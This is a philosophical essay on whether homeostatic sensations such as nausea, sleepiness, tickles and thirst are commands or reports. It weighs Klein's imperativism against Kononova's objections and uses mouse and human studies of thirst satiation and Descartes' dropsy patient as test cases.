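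An imperativist could answer that the severity of nausea is just the priority of its command. Vomiting is unpleasant and wastes food, whereas skipping lunch is easy. On Martínez's model, in which urges have weights, a weak command to empty the stomach might put someone off lunch without making them want to vomit. This is a good answer if people with mild nausea have a faint urge to vomit that other considerations outweigh, but it fails if they have no such urge, as Kononova's description suggests. A very faint urge would be hard to tell from none.

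According to Coninx (2020), in *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action*, Klein allows for commands to the whole body, such as an order to rest, and associates them with nausea and fatigue. This fits the seasick passenger who wants only to lie down. But it adds a third kind of behaviour to Kononova's two, and it gives nausea the same command as fatigue, although the two feel nothing alike.

Klein also holds that people immediately understand what a homeostatic sensation commands, and only have to work out how to do it. Kononova observes that people often take their nausea as a sign that they need to eat. If nausea commands people to empty their stomachs, someone who wonders whether a dry biscuit would help doesn't seem to have understood the command. Perhaps they would eat the biscuit to get rid of the nausea rather than to obey it, as someone might take a painkiller and walk on a sprained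 ankle. Even so, it is much harder to imagine anyone being unsure whether an itch calls for scratching.

### Fatigue and sleepiness

Being exhausted isn't the same as being sleepy, as people with insomnia know. Yet both feelings seem to call for rest. Kononova argues that imperativists have three ways to describe sleepiness, and that none of them works:

- If it is a command to rest, it is the same command as fatigue and should feel the same.
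- If it is a command to rest and close one's eyes, it commands two things.
- If it is a command to do whatever best prepares a person for sleep, it is also a command to avoid blue light and drink chamomile tea.

The obvious command for sleepiness, "Go to sleep!", isn't on her list because she thinks falling asleep is not up to us. But Klein already accepts that some commands are impossible to carry out, as with pain in a missing hand. Parents also order their children to go to sleep, and the children understand them. This command also distinguishes sleepiness from fatigue, because a tired walker who sits on a bench for an hour has obeyed an order to rest but not an order to sleep.

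Her other two objections seem too strict. "Sit down and be quiet!" has two parts, but a teacher can give it as one order, and a pupil who sits down and keeps talking has not obeyed it. As for the chamomile tea, an order to achieve something isn't an order to use every means of achieving it. Someone told to buy milk may take the bus to the shop, but nobody ordered them to take the bus. Martínez and Barlassina rely on the same distinction when they argue that the command in an unpleasant feeling specifies what to do, not how to do it.

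Fatigue and sleepiness are therefore less of a problem for imperativism than nausea is. But the defence works only if the commands specify goals, such as sleep or an empty stomach, rather than particular movements.

### How broad can a command be?

If a command can name any goal, imperativists can easily find one that fits all the behaviour a feeling produces. Klein describes pain as a command to protect part of the body. Kononova points out that vomiting protects people from poison, urinating protects the bladder from rupture, and coughing protects against suffocation. If "Protect the body!" is specific enough to be the content of a feeling, all homeostatic sensations have the same content. Imperativists could then not use content to explain why nausea and thirst feel different.

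According to Coninx, a command can make a feeling the kind of feeling it is only if every instance of that feeling has the command and no other kind of feeling does. She argues that even quite specific commands can fail the second condition. Someone who touches a nettle has an urge to pull their hand away, and so does someone who is terrified by a spider on their hand. In a place with dangerous spiders, pulling away protects the hand in both cases, but the first person is in pain and the second is afraid.

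One could say that the frightened person's command is to get away from the spider, while the command to the person stung by the nettle concerns only the hand. Coninx replies that this difference has no basis in biology, because the pain is equally useful for getting away from the nettle. This is a problem for Klein in particular, since he assigns commands by what the feelings are for.

Klein's own objection to indicativism adds to the problem, because it also applies to commands. Some indicativists say that pain reports a "bodily disturbance", and he objects that this is too vague, since it would cover itches and tickles too. Kononova illustrates his point with a text message from a partner: "There has been a disturbance in the house." It might mean a broken window, a burst pipe or a row with a neighbour, so the recipient wouldn't know what to do. But the command "Protect the house!" would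 hardly be more useful, so if vagueness counts against a report, it should count against a command as well.

Very precise commands would not solve the problem either. Bain doubts that subtle differences in the acts pains command could explain differences such as that between burning and stinging. Commands that detailed would leave people little freedom in how to obey them, and Klein thinks this freedom makes homeostatic sensations better than reflexes.

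On The Brains Blog, Klein says that for difficult pains "there's always a plausible content nearby". He means this as reassurance, but it supports the blog reader's objection that a fitting content is too easy to make up. If some suitable goal is always available, the claim that each feeling has one response can't be proved wrong, so it can't be evidence for anything.

A stricter rule would be to choose the narrowest goal shared by everything a feeling makes people do, and then check whether other feelings have the same goal. By this rule, the urge to urinate is a command to empty the bladder, feeling cold is a command to get warmer, and sleepiness is a command to sleep. Nausea is a command to empty the stomach if the reply about priority works, and otherwise it has no single command. An advantage of the rule is that it allows for feelings with no single command. But indicativists could use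 a similar rule and look for the narrowest state shared by a feeling's causes. For the urge to urinate, they would find a full bladder just as easily.

A very broad command does have a place in a theory of what makes feelings pleasant or unpleasant. Barlassina (2021), in *Valence*, presents a view he developed with Max Khan Hayward, on which every unpleasant feeling has the content "Less of me!" and every pleasant one has the content "More of me!" Nausea and thirst can share a command on this view because it is meant to explain why both are unpleasant, and something else has to distinguish them.

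### Tickles and motor programmes

Kononova's last case is the tickle. Someone tickled in the ribs laughs and squirms to shake off the attacker. A tickle in the throat makes people want to cough, and one in the nose makes them want to sneeze. She thinks all tickles feel similar, so a pure imperativist has to find one act they all command.

The command in a tickle might be "Get it off!", since squirming, coughing and sneezing can all remove something from the place that tickles. But that doesn't explain the laughter. An imperativist might also say that English uses the same word for three different feelings. It is plausible that tickles in the ribs and the nose are different feelings, but less plausible that tickles in the nose and the throat are.

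Kononova's own explanation relies on motor programmes instead of commands. These are routines of movement, hard-wired into the nervous system, that can run without any decision. Her examples are vomiting, breathing, coughing, blinking and urinating, which she says would continue even if the brain's decision-making centres were destroyed. If a tickle in the nose sets off the routine for sneezing, the tickle need not also be an order to sneeze. She says the same about many responses to pain. People pull their hands away from hot objects by reflex, and they sometimes cry out before they feel anything. These responses may all help the body, but that doesn't mean they come from a single command.

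She also argues that a fixed link with behaviour isn't special to bodily feelings. Music gets people moving from a very early age, and people tend to smile and raise their eyebrows when they see a familiar face, but nobody thinks that seeing a face is a command to smile. The signalling account can deal with this example, because seeing a face gives much more information about who is there than about what the viewer will do beyond smiling, so it still counts as a report.

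Motor programmes explain sneezing better than commands do, and probably the act of vomiting too. They conflict with imperativism less than they seem to, because Martínez and Barlassina count motor programmes as imperative. A programme for moving a hand determines what the hand will do and carries little information about the world. On their account, the disagreement is about who or what receives the command. Kononova thinks the body sends instructions to the motor centres, and finds it awkward to suppose that it also sends commands to the person.

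But the person still has to do something. A motor programme can empty the bladder, but it can't find the toilet or decide to wait because the film has only ten minutes left. Someone who is about to be sick has to look for a basin. Fatigue doesn't seem to have a motor programme, because resting might mean finding a chair, asking for a lift home or cancelling a dinner. These cases fit Klein's remark, quoted by Coninx, that "it makes little sense to have a sensation" associated with a state the organism can do nothing about. Kononova herself concludes that homeostatic sensations have some imperative content, so she can't think that motor programmes explain everything these feelings make people do.

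## Thirst: why it stops before the blood has changed

Thirst seems to have a simpler command than nausea, because a thirsty person has only one urge, which is to drink. Puzzlingly, this urge stops while the person is still dehydrated. A walker who empties a bottle of water stops feeling thirsty within a few minutes, but it takes ten minutes or more for enough of the water to reach the blood and dilute it.

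Rolls, Wood and colleagues (1980), in *Thirst following water deprivation in humans*, measured this gap in five men who had gone 24 hours without drinks or moist food. The men's blood was nearly 3 per cent more concentrated than it had been the day before. They were then given an hour to drink tap water, and they drank 65 per cent of their total in the first two and a half minutes. Their ratings of thirst had fallen sharply by then, but their blood was not consistently more dilute until twelve and a half minutes after they started drinking.

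The volume of their blood recovered faster, within about five minutes, so the blood had changed in one respect. But volume probably matters less than concentration. In monkeys that had gone without water, correcting the concentration reduced drinking by 85 per cent, while restoring the volume reduced it by only 5 per cent.

### How thirst starts

Thirst usually starts because the blood has become too concentrated. *The origins of thirst* (Zimmerman, 2020) describes how Bengt Andersson infused salt into the brains of goats in the 1950s. He found a small area in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, where even a tiny amount made the goats drink voraciously at once. The area included the subfornical organ, which can monitor the blood directly because it lies outside the barrier that separates most of the brain from the bloodstream. A neighbouring structure in the front wall of the third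 ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity in the middle of the brain, also detects concentrated blood. Both structures send signals to the median preoptic nucleus, which combines them and passes them on.

The 2025 review *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* notes that damage to these two sensing structures reduces thirst. It describes a thirst system that extends far beyond them, from the brainstem to several regions of the cortex. Many of these regions also help regulate blood pressure and temperature.

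Too little blood can also cause thirst, for example after bleeding, vomiting or diarrhoea. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues, 2016) compared the effects of added salt and low blood volume in mice. An injection of salt quickly activated thirst neurons in the subfornical organ. An injection that lowered blood volume activated the same neurons more slowly and for longer. Drugs that block the hormone angiotensin abolished the response to low volume but not to salt. This is a small example of the pattern Klein relies on, in which different causes lead to one response, though an indicativist could reasonably describe both causes as a shortage of fluid.

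A dry mouth adds to thirst. The earliest theories treated it as one of the main causes, according to *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* (Armstrong and Kavouras, 2019). In *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness* (2008), Denton, McKinley and colleagues argue that a dry mouth only amplifies a thirst that starts in the brain. They point out that sheep, goats, cattle and camels get very thirsty without water even though their mouths never dry out, because they produce saliva continuously to digest their food.

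### Ten thirsty men in a scanner

Denton, Shade and colleagues (1999), in *Neuroimaging of genesis and satiation of thirst and an interoceptor-driven theory*, looked for the brain activity that goes with the feeling of thirst. They made ten men thirsty by infusing a 0.51 M salt solution, more than three times as salty as blood, into a vein. They then scanned the men at several points with positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow in the brain.

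When the men were thirstiest, the scans showed 13 clear increases in activity and nine decreases. The men then took water through a glass straw, rinsed their mouths and spat it out, which reduced their ratings of thirst by 33 per cent. Finally, they drank as much as they liked. Their thirst fell to its starting level, and the researchers scanned them again three minutes later. Blood sodium hardly changes in the first five to ten minutes after a drink, so whatever detects it should still have been active.

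The cingulate cortex is a long fold on the inner surface of each half of the brain. Activity in parts of three of its areas, numbered 24, 31 and 32, persisted after the men wet their mouths but disappeared after they drank. This pattern was clearest in area 32, near the front. In some of area 24, activity had already decreased after the rinse. Denton and colleagues suggested that the activity that lasted until the drink might have an important role in the conscious feeling of thirst.

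PET could not show activity in the hypothalamus, so Egan, Silk and colleagues (2003), in *Neural correlates of the emergence of consciousness of thirst*, repeated the infusion with four people using functional MRI, which shows finer detail. The front wall of the third ventricle became active as the people grew thirsty. When they drank, activity in area 32 dropped steeply, but activity in the ventricle wall barely changed.

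This suggests that the hypothalamus detects the shortage and the cingulate cortex produces the feeling, which would mean that the hypothalamus went on registering a shortage after the thirst had gone. But four people is a very small sample, and the link between area 32 and thirst is only a correlation. In another fMRI study, *Regional brain responses associated with drinking water during thirst*, activity in the same area correlated with how pleasant people found drinking. The area could have more to do with wanting or enjoying water than with feeling short of it.

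The evidence from the hypothalamus is also limited. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that the sensing structures contain many kinds of cell mixed together, which a scanner can't tell apart. If the neurons that promote drinking went quiet while others stayed active, a scan might show no change.

### Neurons that go quiet at the first lick

The team avoided this problem by recording from one kind of cell. They gave the thirst neurons in the subfornical organ of mice a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. The neurons were very active after the mice had gone a night without water. When the mice could drink, the activity started to fall at the first lick and had dropped within a minute, levelling off whenever a mouse paused. The mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to its normal level. Five minutes after the water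 arrived, their blood was still as concentrated as before.

The neurons were also necessary for drinking. When the researchers switched them off with light, dehydrated mice stopped drinking, then started again about two minutes after the light went off. Most of the recordings came from five mice, but a few animals are enough to show an effect this large.

Cold, dry metal in the mouth quietened the neurons, which may explain why sucking ice relieves thirst. Seeing water or licking an empty bottle did not quieten them. Salty water quietened them at first, but their activity rose again after about a minute.

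Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, traced this rebound to the gut. They put water into the stomachs of dehydrated mice through a tube. The thirst neurons became less active after an average of 107 seconds, and the mice did not drink when water became available. Salt solution made the neurons more active, in proportion to its concentration. Cutting the branches of the vagus nerve that run to the gut greatly reduced both effects. When the researchers used light to keep the thirst neurons active, water in the stomach no longer stopped the mice from drinking.

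One proposal is that thirst ends in three steps. First, the mouth and throat signal how much fluid the animal is swallowing, which quietens the thirst neurons while it drinks. The gut then signals how salty the fluid is. The neurons stay quiet if it is water, but become active again if it is brine. Finally, the water reaches the blood, which the brain monitors directly. Some individual neurons in the median preoptic nucleus receive all three kinds of signal.

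The gut's role helps explain why swallowing alone is not enough to keep thirst away. In older experiments, animals whose swallowed water drained out before it reached the stomach stopped drinking only for a while. A full stomach isn't always enough either. Rolls and colleagues mention an 1878 account of a United States cavalry detachment that ran out of water in the desert. When the men found some, they filled their stomachs, vomited, and immediately drank again.

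### Working to make thirst stop

None of these recordings shows whether active thirst neurons are unpleasant for a mouse, but Allen, DeNardo and colleagues (2017) tested this directly in *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive*. They labelled the neurons in the median preoptic nucleus that became active when mice had no water for 48 hours, let the mice drink their fill, and then activated those neurons with light. The mice drank again and pressed a lever for more water, and did both faster when the light pulses were more frequent.

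In another test, the researchers stimulated the neurons continuously, and pressing the lever paused the stimulation for 20 seconds instead of delivering water. Over several half-hour sessions, five mice with labelled thirst neurons learned to press it vigorously, but five control mice did not. The mice with labelled neurons kept pressing throughout each session and pressed more when the stimulation was stronger. William Allen concluded that animals drink to "feel less bad" (quoted in Collins, 2017, *Research uncovers the neurons that drive thirst*). *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about the wider circuit.

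This is good evidence that thirst is unpleasant for mice, or at least that they will work to end whatever the stimulation produces. It is weaker evidence for the command "Drink!", because the mice had no water and pressing a lever doesn't obey that command. Barlassina and Hayward's command "Less of me!" fits the lever pressing better. But an imperativist who prefers "Drink!" can reply that people also try to silence orders they can't obey.

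The urge to drink lasts only while the thirst neurons are active. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) is mainly about hunger, but it also reports an experiment on thirst neurons. Mice licked about 508 times when these neurons were stimulated with water available, compared with three times for unstimulated mice. But an hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on how much they drank afterwards. We would expect this result if thirst were a command that holds only while it is being given, but also if it were a current reading of the body's water.

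In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied how thirst affects the rest of the brain. They recorded from 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. The mice got a drop of water if they licked after one smell, but nothing if they licked after another. The mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they had drunk enough and stopped responding.

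In a thirsty mouse, the smell that signalled water set off activity in the olfactory regions within about 150 milliseconds and in every recorded region within about 300. The mouse did not lick until almost a second after the smell began. In a mouse that had drunk enough, the same smell produced only a brief response and no licking. About 35 per cent of the neurons also changed their background activity with thirst, even before the smell was released. When the researchers stimulated the hypothalamic thirst neurons of mice that had stopped licking, the mice started licking again, and activity across the brain returned to its thirsty pattern.

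So thirst affects how a mouse responds to a smell, as well as how much it drinks. That fits Martínez's idea of an urge as a weight in a larger decision better than the idea of an urge as a single instruction to the muscles. It doesn't show whether the urge is a report of dehydration or a command to find water, since either could have this effect if it were widely distributed.

### An order carried out or a better forecast?

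If thirst signals "You are short of water", it is inaccurate every time someone has a long drink, because the feeling stops at least ten minutes before the shortage ends.

Imperativists can easily explain why thirst stops before the blood has recovered. They take thirst to be the command "Drink!", which, like "Shut the door!", no longer applies once somebody has carried it out. Since the command is about drinking and not about the blood, it isn't a mistake for thirst to stop first.

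Indicativists can revise their account to say that thirst represents how short of water the body will be once it has absorbed what is already in the gut. On this view, the feeling fades after a drink because the predicted shortage is smaller. Both of Zimmerman's teams describe the thirst neurons as predicting how food and drink will affect the body.

The mouse experiments separate drinking from getting water, so they can help to compare the two explanations.

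| What the mouse got | Activity of its thirst neurons | Had it drunk? | Was usable water on the way to its blood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water from a bottle | Fell and stayed low | Yes | Yes |
| Salty water from a bottle | Fell, then rose again | Yes | No |
| Water through a tube into the stomach | Fell | No | Yes |
| Cold, dry metal in the mouth | Fell | No | No |
| An empty bottle | Did not change | No | No |

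A forecast explains thirst better than an order does. It accounts for why water through a tube ends the thirst of a mouse that hasn't drunk anything, and why salty water quietens the neurons only until signals from the gut correct the estimate. The response to cold metal looks like the result of a false forecast. If the feeling is the order "Drink!", the mouse given salty water has obeyed it and the mouse given water through a tube has not, yet only the second mouse's neurons stay quiet.

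An imperativist can avoid this by saying that the command is "Take in water!", which names a goal instead of a movement. The mouse with the tube has then reached the goal, though not by its own efforts, and the mouse with the brine has not. But the brain has to track whether the goal has been met, and the best way would be to forecast how much water the body will have. The imperativist can say that this forecast controls when the command stops without being part of its content.

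The amount people drink also needs explaining, since a sip would obey the command "Drink!" but would not quench a person's thirst. Before they drank, the men in Rolls and colleagues' experiment guessed how many cups they could manage, and their guesses correlated very closely with what they drank (r = 0.945). They may have felt how much water their bodies lacked, or felt a command to drink a certain amount. They may also have known from experience how much they drink after a day without water.

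The best argument that the thirst signal is a report involves the kidneys, which retain water in response to the hormone vasopressin. Kim, Madara and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*, describe how, before the blood has changed, drinking suppresses the neurons that release this hormone. Zimmerman adds that the brain also uses the combined signals from mouth, gut and blood to adjust blood pressure and mood. A single estimate of the body's water therefore guides several different responses, just as the sound of rain can lead people to bring in the washing or close a skylight. By Martínez and Klein's test, such a signal looks more like a report than a command.

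But the test applies to the neurons' signal, not necessarily to the feeling. A thirsty person can decide to drink but can't decide to release vasopressin. The feeling could be a command that the brain issues on the basis of its estimate. The experiments make it very likely that the brain forms such an estimate, but they don't show that the person who feels thirsty is aware of it.

### "Dehydration; drink!"

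Perhaps the feeling is both a report and a command. Ruth Millikan introduced pushmi-pullyu representations in 1995 and named them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her examples is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. It reports that there is food here and directs the chicks to come and eat it. A chick can respond to the call directly, without first having to learn that there is food, remember that it wants food, and work out that it should go.

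Millikan thought such representations were more basic than pure reports or pure commands. They are also more than a report plus a command, because the call has both contents at once and the chick needs only one response to it. The call is correct if there is food and successful if the chicks come.

In the same way, thirst could convey "Dehydration; drink!" This would explain how thirst can both inform people and move them. Kononova notes that philosophers have often called this kind of theory promising without explicitly defending it. She formulates it for all homeostatic sensations and then argues against it.

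The way thirst ends is already a problem for the simplest version. After a long drink, the person has carried out the command, but the report of dehydration would still be true, and a single representation can't stop and continue at the same time. The obvious fix is to replace the report of dehydration with the forecast, so that both parts end together.

Kononova objects that anticipatory thirst, which comes before there is any shortage, can't be a forecast of one. If it were, drinking in response would prevent the shortage, so the forecast would be true only when people ignored it.

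This kind of thirst is common, because animals do much of their drinking at meals. Zimmerman and colleagues gave food but no water to mice that had fasted overnight. Activity in the mice's thirst neurons rose from the start of the meal and levelled off within 15 minutes, before their blood had become more concentrated. Switching the neurons off greatly reduced how much the mice drank with their food but not how much they ate.

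One reply to Kononova is that the forecast is conditional. "You will be short of water unless you drink" remains true if the person drinks, just as a dentist who says a tooth will need to come out unless it is filled isn't wrong when the patient gets the filling. This reply works, but it includes drinking in what is reported, so the report looks suspiciously like the command it is supposed to accompany.

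A better reply is that the thirst is about the present. Some banks show an available balance, which subtracts payments that have not yet left the account. Someone who has just paid for a sofa can have too little available money today, even if the payment takes three days to go through. Transferring more money tomorrow would change the balance, but it wouldn't make today's figure false. Salty food in the stomach is like the payment for the sofa, and water in the stomach is like a transfer that has not yet arrived. If thirst reports the body's available balance of water, it can start before the blood gets more concentrated and stop before it gets more dilute, and be correct both times.

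This reply covers thirst at meals, where the food is already inside the animal. It would not cover thirst that arose in preparation for something that had not started, such as a long night without water. To explain that kind of thirst, the indicativist would have to return to the conditional forecast.

Kononova's other objection is about where people feel nausea. A seasick passenger feels sick in the stomach, although seasickness starts with conflicting signals from the eyes and the inner ear. If the reporting half of the nausea is about that conflict, it seems to put the conflict in the wrong place. The commanding half could explain the location instead, since the passenger has an urge to empty the stomach. But then the theory depends on the imperativist's account of felt location, which she thinks fails for these feelings in general. An indicativist might answer that nausea reports a state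 of the stomach, which does change during seasickness, but that report would leave out the cause.

She concludes that the pure theories and the pushmi-pullyu theory both mistakenly treat a homeostatic sensation as a simple state with a single layer of content. She sketches an "impure and complex" alternative that allows both indicative and imperative content and spreads it over more than one layer.

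The experiments on thirst give this idea some support. Rinsing the mouth relieved part of the men's thirst, but the activity in area 32 remained, so thirst seems to have parts that can change separately. One layer might concern the mouth and another the need for water. But someone could keep adding layers until the theory fitted any result. The theory is useful only if it predicts which layers a feeling has before anyone finds that part of the feeling can disappear.

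### Several ways to make someone drink

The philosopher Matthew Fulkerson uses thirst as his main example in a 2021 analysis of what he calls sensory motivations. He thinks that thirst motivates people through several mechanisms at once. On his view, these mechanisms together make up the urge to drink, and no single ingredient, such as a command or an unpleasant quality, fully explains it.

Mice will work to stop the activity of their thirst neurons, which suggests that thirst motivates them by being unpleasant. Thirst also makes signs of water more effective, as with the smell in the brain recordings, and makes water more enjoyable. In *From Thirst to Satiety*, Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017) gave thirsty people water in small steps while scanning their brains. The people's thirst and their pleasure in the water both fell as they drank. In The Scientist's *Why does drinking water feel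 so rewarding when one is parched*, the biologist Yuki Oka describes satiation and the rewarding feeling as "separable components".

Fulkerson's view depends on the mechanisms being separable, because otherwise they could all be effects of one command. In Rolls and colleagues' experiment, for example, the men had made up their water shortage within about 20 minutes, but they kept taking small drinks. They said this was to get rid of an unpleasant taste and a "tacky" mouth. The state of the mouth was enough to make them drink when they no longer needed water.

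A command could still be one of the mechanisms. But if unpleasantness, pleasure and a dry mouth can each make people drink, imperativists can't defend their view by saying that only a command would explain the urge. They could say instead that "Drink!" describes the joint effect of all the mechanisms, which seems true but doesn't explain that effect.

### Where do people feel thirst?

Klein denies that people feel thirst in a particular place. This fits his theory, because an itch commands scratching at a particular spot, while thirst commands drinking, which isn't directed at any spot on the body. Armstrong, who was not an imperativist, also denied that thirst is felt in a particular place.

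Thirsty people tend to describe thirst differently. The five men who went a day without drinking noticed their dry, tacky mouths most, and they attributed their thirst mainly to dryness in the mouth and throat. If Klein's claim is about ordinary thirst, it doesn't fit these reports.

Denton's rinsing experiment is more favourable to him. The men were still about two-thirds as thirsty after wetting their mouths, so most of their thirst did not depend on dryness. Dryness may account for even less than the other third, because the rinse may have reduced the men's need to drink as well as the dryness. In mice, fluid or cold metal in the mouth quietens the thirst neurons themselves.

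The mouth can also feel dry without the stronger urge to drink, as it did when the men kept sipping after their bodies had recovered. Klein could reasonably treat the dry mouth as a separate feeling with its own small command, "Wet your mouth!", which does concern a place. Ordinary thirst would then be felt in the mouth and throat because of the dryness, and the stronger urge to drink could persist without that dryness.

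Some doubt remains about the urge, because the men rated how thirsty they were after the rinse, not where they felt it. They may still have felt thirst in the throat, even with a wet mouth. A simple test would be to ask thirsty people to point to where they feel their thirst before and after a rinse.

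## Descartes' patient with dropsy: thirst that should not be obeyed

People can be thirsty even when their bodies hold too much water. Descartes discusses such a case in the last part of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). The patient has dropsy, an old name for swelling from retained fluid. His throat is dry and he wants to drink, but drinking will make him worse.

By this point in the book, Descartes has argued that God made him and is not a deceiver, and he thinks God gave people bodily feelings for their own good. He writes that if he were merely lodged in his body like a pilot in a ship, he would understand that it needed drink without feeling thirst, as a pilot sees that the ship is damaged. He feels thirst because his mind and body are so closely joined, and the feeling helps to keep both healthy. But the patient's thirst works against his health, so God seems to have misled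 him.

Descartes finds the patient's thirst harder to excuse than the mistake of someone who eats poison in a tasty dish, because the patient wants the drink that will harm him. The other person wants only the taste and doesn't know about the poison, and no human being can know everything. Descartes also rejects the excuse that illness has corrupted the patient's nature, because a sick man is as much God's creature as a healthy one.

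Descartes compares the patient's body to a badly made clock, which obeys the laws of nature as exactly as a good one. When we call the clock faulty, we are only comparing it with what its maker wanted, and Descartes thinks that calling a sick body faulty is also only a comparison, if the body is considered as a machine. But the patient also has a mind, and Descartes insists that it is "really an error of nature" when a whole person is thirsty and drink would be harmful.

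### Why the best arrangement misfires

Descartes explains the error by picturing a nerve as a taut cord from the foot to the brain. A pull halfway along moves the brain end just as a pull at the foot would, so the mind feels pain in the foot either way. Each movement in the brain can produce only one sensation, and the best one is the one that most often helps to preserve a healthy person. A dry throat usually means that the body needs water, so the movement it sets off produces thirst. In dropsy the throat is dry for another reason, but it sets off the same movement, which produces the same thirst.

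Suppose someone's throat is dry 1,000 times and water would help on 990 of them. If a dry throat always makes them thirsty, the thirst is harmful ten times, but if it never does, they miss 990 useful warnings. Descartes concludes that it is much better for thirst to mislead people when they have dropsy than to mislead them all the time when they are well. He adds that they can often catch such errors with memory, reason and their other senses.

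This argument is good if a movement in the brain can have only one effect and every dry throat causes the same movement. It is less clear why an all-powerful God would have to accept those limits. Klein gives much the same answer about useless pains, but he avoids this problem because evolution need not produce a perfect design.

### Did Descartes think thirst was a command?

Many scholars now think Descartes took sensations to be reports of how things are. Gottlieb and Parvizian agree about sight and hearing but argue that he took thirst, hunger and pain to be commands. They think any reading of him must meet two requirements.

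They call one of these requirements Strong Health-Preservation. Descartes says that God chose, from all possible sensations, the ones that best protect health, so a reading has to explain why thirst protects health better than any other sensation would. The other requirement, Anti-Inflation, comes from Descartes' physics. He held that matter has only geometrical properties, such as size and shape, so an accurate sensation can't attribute any other kind of property to the body.

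Alison Simmons proposed in 1999 that thirst represents dehydration, hunger represents malnutrition and pain represents damage. Knowing these things would be useful, so her reading can meet the health requirement. But Raffaella De Rosa objected that being dehydrated is not a geometrical property and can't be reduced to one. In 2008, Simmons conceded that such properties have no place in matter as Descartes understood it.

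De Rosa holds that sensations represent size, shape and location, though in an obscure and confused way. This fits Descartes' physics, but Gottlieb and Parvizian doubt that such sensations would keep anyone alive. They argue that learning that part of one's body contained a disturbance of a certain shape would be no more motivating than seeing a glass bottle of amber liquid in the fridge.

Simmons later suggested that the mind projects the unpleasantness of its sensations onto bodies and so comes to see those bodies as harmful. Gottlieb and Parvizian reply that, on this view, a later judgement represents the bodies as harmful, while the sensation itself conveys nothing.

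The command "Drink!" meets both requirements, since it tells people what to do without attributing any property to the body. Gottlieb and Parvizian also find support in Descartes' wording. He rarely uses his usual word for representing, *repraesentare*, when he writes about these feelings. His verb for what hunger and thirst do is *admonere*, which means to warn, advise or admonish. He also writes that pain prompts the mind to try as hard as it can to remove whatever is hurting the body.

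This evidence is stronger for pain than for thirst. When Descartes explains why a dry throat produces thirst, he says that nothing is more useful than "to be made aware that we have need of drink". That sounds much more like a report than an order. Warnings and advice can be reports too, as when someone says that the ice is thin. Gottlieb and Parvizian could answer that people infer their need for drink from the command, but that isn't the obvious reading.

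They prefer to read Descartes as a pure imperativist but allow that he may have held a mixed view, on which thirst also reports something. The mixed reading fits his sentence better, but its defenders would still have to explain how a "need of drink" could be a geometrical property, unless Descartes was speaking loosely.

Their argument from God's goodness also fits awkwardly with the dropsy case. As far as they know, Descartes never discusses itches, but they suggest he would not have interpreted an itch as the command "Scratch!", because God would then be ordering people to damage their skin. He would have preferred an order to get rid of the disturbance. Yet on their reading, God's design also gives the patient with dropsy an order to drink. They could reply that drinking is usually good for thirsty people, whereas scratching often isn't good for itchy ones, but then the two cases differ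 only in how often obeying the order does good.

### A false report or a bad order?

If thirst is a report that the body is short of water, the patient's thirst is false. If it is instead the order "Drink!", it can't be false, but obeying it can harm him. Gottlieb and Parvizian say that his thirst is still deceptive, because it feels exactly like healthy thirst and so gives him no clue that he shouldn't drink.

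Kononova objects that pure imperativists can't distinguish pathological pains from normal ones. The same objection applies to thirst, because the command "Drink!" has the same content in dropsy as after a long walk. Klein's answer about useless pains, applied to thirst, would be that the fault lies in the system that issues the command.

Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, is a common cause of the swelling that doctors once called dropsy. Strong thirst is a characteristic symptom of heart failure, according to *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*. In 1975, Ramsay and colleagues produced heart failure in dogs by narrowing the large vein that carries blood back to the heart from the lower body. The dogs drank much more than before, but a drug that blocks angiotensin, the hormone behind thirst after blood loss, greatly reduced this increase.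 In other dogs, a surgical connection between an artery and a large vein raised the pressure in their veins and gave them extra fluid. These dogs drank less than usual.

The dogs' thirst seems to have depended on their circulation and not simply on how much fluid they had. After an injury, poor blood flow back to the heart often means that the animal has lost blood and should drink. A narrowed vein also reduces this flow, but drinking won't widen it. This explanation is very similar to Descartes', except that it involves a hormone rather than a cord.

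If that is how thirst arises in heart failure, neither side has described the problem quite correctly. The thirst might be a true report that too little blood is returning to the heart, and drinking could still be a bad idea. The system that produces the command might also be working properly, since it would do the same after a wound, in which case the fault is in the heart. By contrast, a reader of The Brains Blog suggested to Klein an example in which the system that controls hunger is itself broken, because a mutation stops the person's body from responding to the hormone that signals it has enough fat.

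Imperativists can cover both cases by saying that an order misfires when obeying it doesn't do what such orders are for. This gives Kononova the distinction she wants, but imperativists must then admit that the distinction isn't part of the feeling's content. Indicativists would have to make the same admission about heart failure if the thirst turned out to be a true report.

Whether these patients should resist their thirst is also less certain than Descartes assumed. *Management of Hyponatremia in Heart Failure* describes European guidelines from 2021 that recommend less than 800 to 1,000 ml of fluid a day for patients with too much fluid. But in FRESH-UP, a large trial, patients who could drink freely suffered less from thirst than patients on a restriction and showed no sign of harm from drinking. *Optimal fluid management strategies in patients with heart failure* combined four trials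 with 747 patients and found no significant difference in deaths or in returns to hospital for heart failure.

So some patients may have been ignoring a reasonable thirst on their doctors' advice. But the trials don't show that patients with severe swelling can drink without limit. *The effect of a change in fluid intake advice on outcomes* points out that the two groups in FRESH-UP differed in fluid intake by only about 280 ml a day, roughly a glass of water.

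### The urge to smoke

Klein counts the urge to smoke as a homeostatic sensation. Kononova notes that he thinks such sensations need not be innate and that new ones can join the class. In his review of Klein's book, Bain lists the urge to smoke with the urges to breathe and urinate, as feelings that make people keep some quantity within an acceptable range. For smokers, that quantity is presumably the level of nicotine in the body, which stretches the usual idea of homeostasis because nobody needs nicotine to live.

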